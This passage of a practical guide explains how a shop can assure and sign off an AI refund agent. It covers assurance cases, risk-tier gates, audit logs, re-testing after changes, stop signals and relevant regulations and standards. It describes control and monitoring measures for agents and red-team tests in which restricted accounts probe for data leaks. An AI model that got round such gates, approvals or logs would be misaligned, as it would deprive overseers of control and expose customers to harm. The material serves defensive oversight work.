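Park and colleagues tested the ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, assuming reviewers had time to check 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone found almost as many wrong answers as their method, but reviewers could have corrected only 43 of those from the available evidence, compared with about 102 under their method. No people took part, and the researchers set the fixability and harm scores themselves. When they weighted errors by severity,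 their ranking also left more harm unreviewed, because it favoured errors that were easy to fix. That would be a serious drawback for the shop, which can stop a bad refund by refusing it even if nobody knows the right amount. In the shop's approval queue, fixability should therefore mean the chance that the employee recognises the error.

Choosing the right cases for human review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. On 8,000 medium-risk calls, a difference of that size would be 768 reviews a month, or $1,536. When the shop compares two models for its agent, it should therefore measure how much review each needs to reach the same reliability, as well as how often each is right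 alone.

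## Judging readiness and checking again after changes

Somebody has to decide whether the refund agent may deal with real customers. Suppose this is the shop's head of customer service, who didn't build the agent but will have to answer for its mistakes. She has test reports, proofs about gates and a measure of how often the employee who approves large refunds catches errors. An assurance case connects this evidence to a claim that she can accept, reject or narrow.

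### An assurance case for the refund agent

The top claim needs limits, so that everyone can tell when it stops applying:

```
For the next six months, and for up to 2,000 domestic refund
requests a month, version 12 of the refund agent will do no more
harm than the shop has agreed to accept.
```

The shop has agreed to accept up to 20 mishandled requests a month, but no disclosure of one customer's orders to another and no refund above $50 without an employee's approval. "Version 12" covers the model, instructions, tools, permissions and gates, because a change to any of them could make the claim false.

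Suppose the shop has gathered this evidence for each risk tier:

| Tier | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent can read only the customer's own orders | Tests of `read_order`, and failed attempts to reach other orders from test accounts | Staff notes on an order may mention other people |
| Medium | The agent mishandles fewer than 1% of requests, and its unapproved refunds never exceed $1,000 a day | 299 clean runs, a proof of the daily cap, the classifier's catch rate on the shop's own cases, and an undo drill | Next month's messages may differ from the test messages |
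| High | Refunds above $50 need approval of the exact call, and the employee catches at least 80% of bad ones | Tests of the gate at $50 and $50.01 and with split refunds, and 34 of 40 planted refunds caught | The employee may tire, or fraudsters may change their methods |

For the low tier, the shop could copy a test described in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at a property company, using seven user accounts and four kinds of business data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about data they weren't allowed to see. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, which could reveal leaks that testers might miss when reading a single answer.

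In the undo drill, an employee makes ten wrong refunds from a test account without warning her colleagues. The shop counts how many refunds her colleagues recover before the one-hour hold ends. A written recovery procedure is weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether it works on a busy Saturday.

The head of customer service shouldn't accept the last sub-claim as written, because the sample is too small to support "at least 80%". The review caught 34 of 40 planted refunds (85%), but the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 93%. At that catch rate, the shop would need about 250 planted refunds to support the claim, or it could lower the claim to 70%. If the planted refunds were ones the classifier had allowed, a $2 review that catches 70% of them pays for itself once a wrong refund costs more than about $1,680, so it would still be worthwhile at $2,000.

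In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) proposes rules for deciding when evidence counts. Each source of evidence can establish only certain properties. A unit test, for example, can't show that somebody had the authority to approve a refund. A pass can't cancel a failure on the same claim, so if a person finds a disclosure in a run that a model graded as clean, the claim fails. Evidence counts only for the exact version that produced it. Koch provides a design and reference code but doesn't show that the rules improve results in production.

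Some decisions have no agreed right answer, such as whether to refund a customer on day 34. For these, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes comparative arguments, which argue that a system is safe because it is no worse than what it replaces. The shop could give its employees the same late requests and have someone rate all the decisions without knowing who made them. But if nobody has ever checked the employees' decisions, getting equal ratings shows only that the agent does no additional harm.

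Sign-off can come in stages. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout and describes how Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents. At first, only the agency's own staff could use the agents, with only the agents' built-in tools and on low-risk systems. The agency used this phase to prepare central logging and further controls. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The head of customer service could similarly approve drafts now, refunds up to $20 for a tenth of customers next month, and the full $50 limit only if an audit of those refunds finds few errors.

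### When nobody can list what the agent will do

Lee and colleagues explain that conventional sign-off in aviation or rail starts from a precise specification. Engineers then identify the hazards and show how the design deals with each one. Sign-off for an agent can't start this way, because nobody can fully list the activities that the manager is approving. Three recent proposals instead specify what must be true before an action takes effect.

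#### Contracts with probabilities

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because an agent's possible failures can't be listed in advance. The paper divides the checks into three layers. Each layer has a contract that guarantees some property with a stated probability if the layer's assumption holds, and the next layer assumes that property.

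In one example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the care home's policies. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is taking place there. The functional layer controls how the robot moves.

The probabilities combine as follows, where *U*, *O* and *F* mean that each layer's guarantee holds:

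```
P(U, O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

P(U, O and F) ≥ 1 − (P(not U) + P(not O) + P(not F))
```

If the three guarantees fail in at most 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of runs respectively, all three hold in at least 98.4% of runs, however the failures are related. For the shop's 2,000 requests a month, that allows up to 32 runs with a broken guarantee. She can compare this number with the harm the shop has agreed to accept, even though nobody has listed the ways a run might fail.

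The three percentages are hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating them from runs that aren't independent is an open problem, as is keeping the guarantees valid when conditions change. Their paper is a position paper, and its argument for exactly three layers depends partly on physical movement, which doesn't apply to a refund agent. The shop can still use the basic method of writing down what each check assumes. For example, the refund gate assumes that the login identifies the customer, so somebody also has to provide evidence that it does.

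#### Certificates for single actions

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose that an agent should hold no credentials and only propose actions. A proposal then goes through these steps:

1. A program turns the proposal into a precise contract that names the resource, the change and how to reverse it.
2. It collects the relevant evidence and calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the evidence.
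3. It scores the possible consequences, which determines the checks and human approvals the action needs.
4. If the action passes, the program signs a certificate that is valid only for that contract, evidence, policy version and a limited time.
5. A separate broker verifies the certificate, checks that the system hasn't changed in the meantime, and carries out the action.

The shop's function for running approved refunds already works similarly. He and Yu also number the certificates, much as Shajari numbers the versions of an agent's authority. The shop can then cancel all pending actions by raising the current number.

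The person signing off then approves the rules for issuing certificates instead of a list of actions. But a certificate doesn't prove that an action is right. He and Yu acknowledge that attackers who take over an authorised source could supply false evidence with a valid signature. They ran a prototype on 500 sample contracts in 2,500 admission attempts, and describe the results as preliminary measurements of feasibility. The prototype shows that such a system can be built, but not that it reduces harm in real use.

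#### A verification layer based on the V-model

The V-model in software engineering pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing that has the same scope. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, apply this to every run of an agent:

| What the run specifies | What the paired check examines | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The final answer | Did the customer get a decision on her lamp? |
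| The subtasks and how they connect | The combined intermediate results | Does the reply promise the amount that the shop paid? |
| A single step | The result of that step | Did `read_order` return order 1001? |

Ordinary code controls the run and enforces each verdict. If a check rejects something, the agent redoes only the level that failed. After a fixed number of rejections, it stops and reports which level it couldn't complete. Every run therefore ends with either an answer that the checks accepted or a stated reason for stopping.

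The pilot was very small, with 47 runs of one 8-billion-parameter model on five questions that each required linking four facts. The two versions without verification answered none of ten questions, and all their runs ended at a limit on steps or tokens. A version with verification but no separate planning stage answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections, and a model acting as judge made the other. Adding a planning stage made results worse.

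These results suggest that fixed checks that take little computation can help a weak model stop for a stated reason. They provide little evidence about stronger models, which may fail by giving confident wrong answers, a failure that never occurred in the pilot. The pilot also tested the checks together with other changes to the loop, such as shortening long tool results, so it can't separate their effects. Afoud and Wu didn't build the middle pair of the V-model, because answering such questions involves no combined product to inspect. The shop would need that pair to compare a reply with the refund it describes.

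### What to record for each run

Three months after the lamp refund, an auditor may ask why the shop paid $40 on day 34. The log that developers keep for reproducing faults answers part of her question. To reconstruct the decision without repeating it, she also needs to know which version ran, what it was permitted to do, and what each check and approver decided:

```
run:          48213, order 1001
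agent:        version 12 (model version, settings, instructions, tools)
permissions:  own orders only, refunds up to $50
context:      everything the model read before this call
call:         issue_refund(1001, 40)
gate:         version 7, allowed (day total $930, customer total $0)
classifier:   version 3, allowed
approval:     none required
result:       paid, confirmed by the payment provider
```

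The shop needs to save a separate copy of the context for each call, because some agents shorten their history during a run. The gate's entry includes the totals it used, since "allowed" alone wouldn't show whether it used the right figures. For a larger refund, the approval entry would record the employee's name, the time, the exact call and what her screen showed. A digest can reveal that somebody altered a record, but the shop also has to keep the record itself.

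Koch distinguishes between permission to act, the attempt, the observed outcome and whether that outcome was acceptable. The difference matters if the payment provider doesn't respond. The log should then record the outcome as "unknown", and the program should check with the provider before trying again. Otherwise, the customer may be paid twice and receive $80.

IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of failed runs. The agent's account should be able to add entries but not edit them. Because the logs contain customers' messages and addresses, the shop also has to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

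### Which changes reopen the case

Each piece of evidence depends on particular parts of the system, so a change reopens only the sub-claims that rely on the changed part. For the refund agent, the dependencies look like this:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Statistics about the agent's choices, and catch rates for its errors | The full set of customer messages, the attack tests and the catch-rate tests |
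| Instructions | Statistics about the agent's choices | A comparison of both versions, or the full set if the meaning changes |
| Tool | Its risk ratings and unit tests, and proofs that mention it | The ratings, tool tests and gate tests, then a comparison of both versions |
| Permission or cap | The limits on the worst case | Access tests, tests at the new limit, and the choice of checks for that tier |
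| Refund policy | The expected results in the tests | The requirements, gates and expected results, then the full set |
| User population | The claim that test messages resemble real ones | A new sample of messages, new attack tests and a fresh error rate |

The proof of the daily cap still holds after a change of model, because it doesn't depend on what the model chooses. This is a practical reason to put limits in gates, especially for a shop that changes models several times a year.

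IMDA suggests grading reviews by risk. It gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change and a new model as an example of a material one, which may need a full review. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. This is a sensible default, but a small edit can have a large effect, as the change from 30 to 60 days did, so the shop should grade an edit by the sub-claims it affects. For higher-risk work, Koch's rule is to gather more of the evidence again when the shop can't tell what depends on a change.

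Small changes can also add up. If each of ten edits lowers the success rate by one point, comparing each version with the previous one may never show a clear drop, even though the total drop is ten points. The shop should compare each new version with the one the head of customer service approved.

Some changes come from outside the shop. Lee and colleagues warn that a provider may update the model without notice. Running the same set of messages every night can reveal larger changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also predicts that organisations' agents will increasingly deal with agents outside their control. If customers begin sending their own agents to ask for refunds, messages could arrive faster and include more systematic attempts to find the limits, so results from human customers would no longer be enough.

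### When to stop or narrow the agent

The case should name the warning signs and the response to each before the agent starts work:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| An event that the case treats as impossible, such as a refund above the order's price | Stop all actions and find out which assumption was false |
| A working gate blocks repeated attempts to read other customers' orders | Stop the run and have a person examine it |
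| Four or more errors in a monthly audit of 100 random requests | Return to drafts until the shop finds the cause |
| The employee misses more planted refunds, or approves them within seconds | Stop delegating large refunds |
| Employees fail an undo drill | Lower the refund cap or hold refunds for longer |
| The model version or type of customer changes without a new test | Return to the last tested version, or to drafts |

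The audit threshold is four errors in a random sample of 100. If the agent mishandles 1% of requests, as claimed, it would reach that threshold less than 2% of the time. It would reach a threshold of three about 8% of the time, causing a false alarm roughly once a year. For refunds above the order's price, one case is enough to show that the code, the records or an assumption is wrong, because the proof rules out such refunds.

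IMDA recommends setting a response for each kind of alert, from a scheduled review to halting the agent until a person has assessed the problem. As intermediate steps, Bensalem and colleagues describe lowering the agent's level of autonomy, removing some of its tools, or shortening the time it can act before the next checkpoint.

Stopping the agent works only if the shop can manage without it. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over, which leaves a company unable to do that work when an agent fails. The shop could have employees handle a few refunds from start to finish every week. It should also practise switching the agent off, including cancelling approved refunds that haven't yet gone out.

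### What laws and standards ask in December 2026

#### Binding rules

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, including many systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to education. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic event logs and effective human oversight. Companies using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, so a company with such a system has to check which dates now apply.

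Other laws apply to an agent as they do to an employee or a conventional program. If consumer law entitles a customer to a refund, the shop still owes it even if the agent refuses. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that following IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

#### Voluntary standards and commitments

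OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard for checking an agent's actions, which is part of the security organisation's generative AI project. Under the standard, an agent platform provides hooks, where a separate policy check runs before an action such as a tool call. The check can allow, deny or modify the action, according to the launch announcement on Business Wire. Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, also lists asking about the action and deferring it. The standard includes formats for recording decisions and for listing an agent's components.

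Conforming to ACS would make the shop's gates easier to move to another platform, but wouldn't show that their rules are right. Buyers should also check which "ACS" a product supports, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that it aims to address problems of security, identity and how agents work together. The law firm Pillsbury adds that one strand covers testing and assurance, and expects the work may influence purchasing requirements and perhaps regulators. A customer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

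Functional-safety standards concern systems whose malfunction could injure people. IEC 61508 is the general standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to use AI in or alongside safety functions, but it gives guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. These documents would matter for an agent that controls machinery, though none was written for refunds.

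The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. It has no legal force, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, although it suggests that lawmakers might later turn its recommendations into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits, which include monitoring models during training and deployment and having an internal team check that the controls work.

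According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. These commitments cover the companies' own models, so a team that builds an agent on one of them still has to produce its own evidence about the agent's tools, caps and gates.
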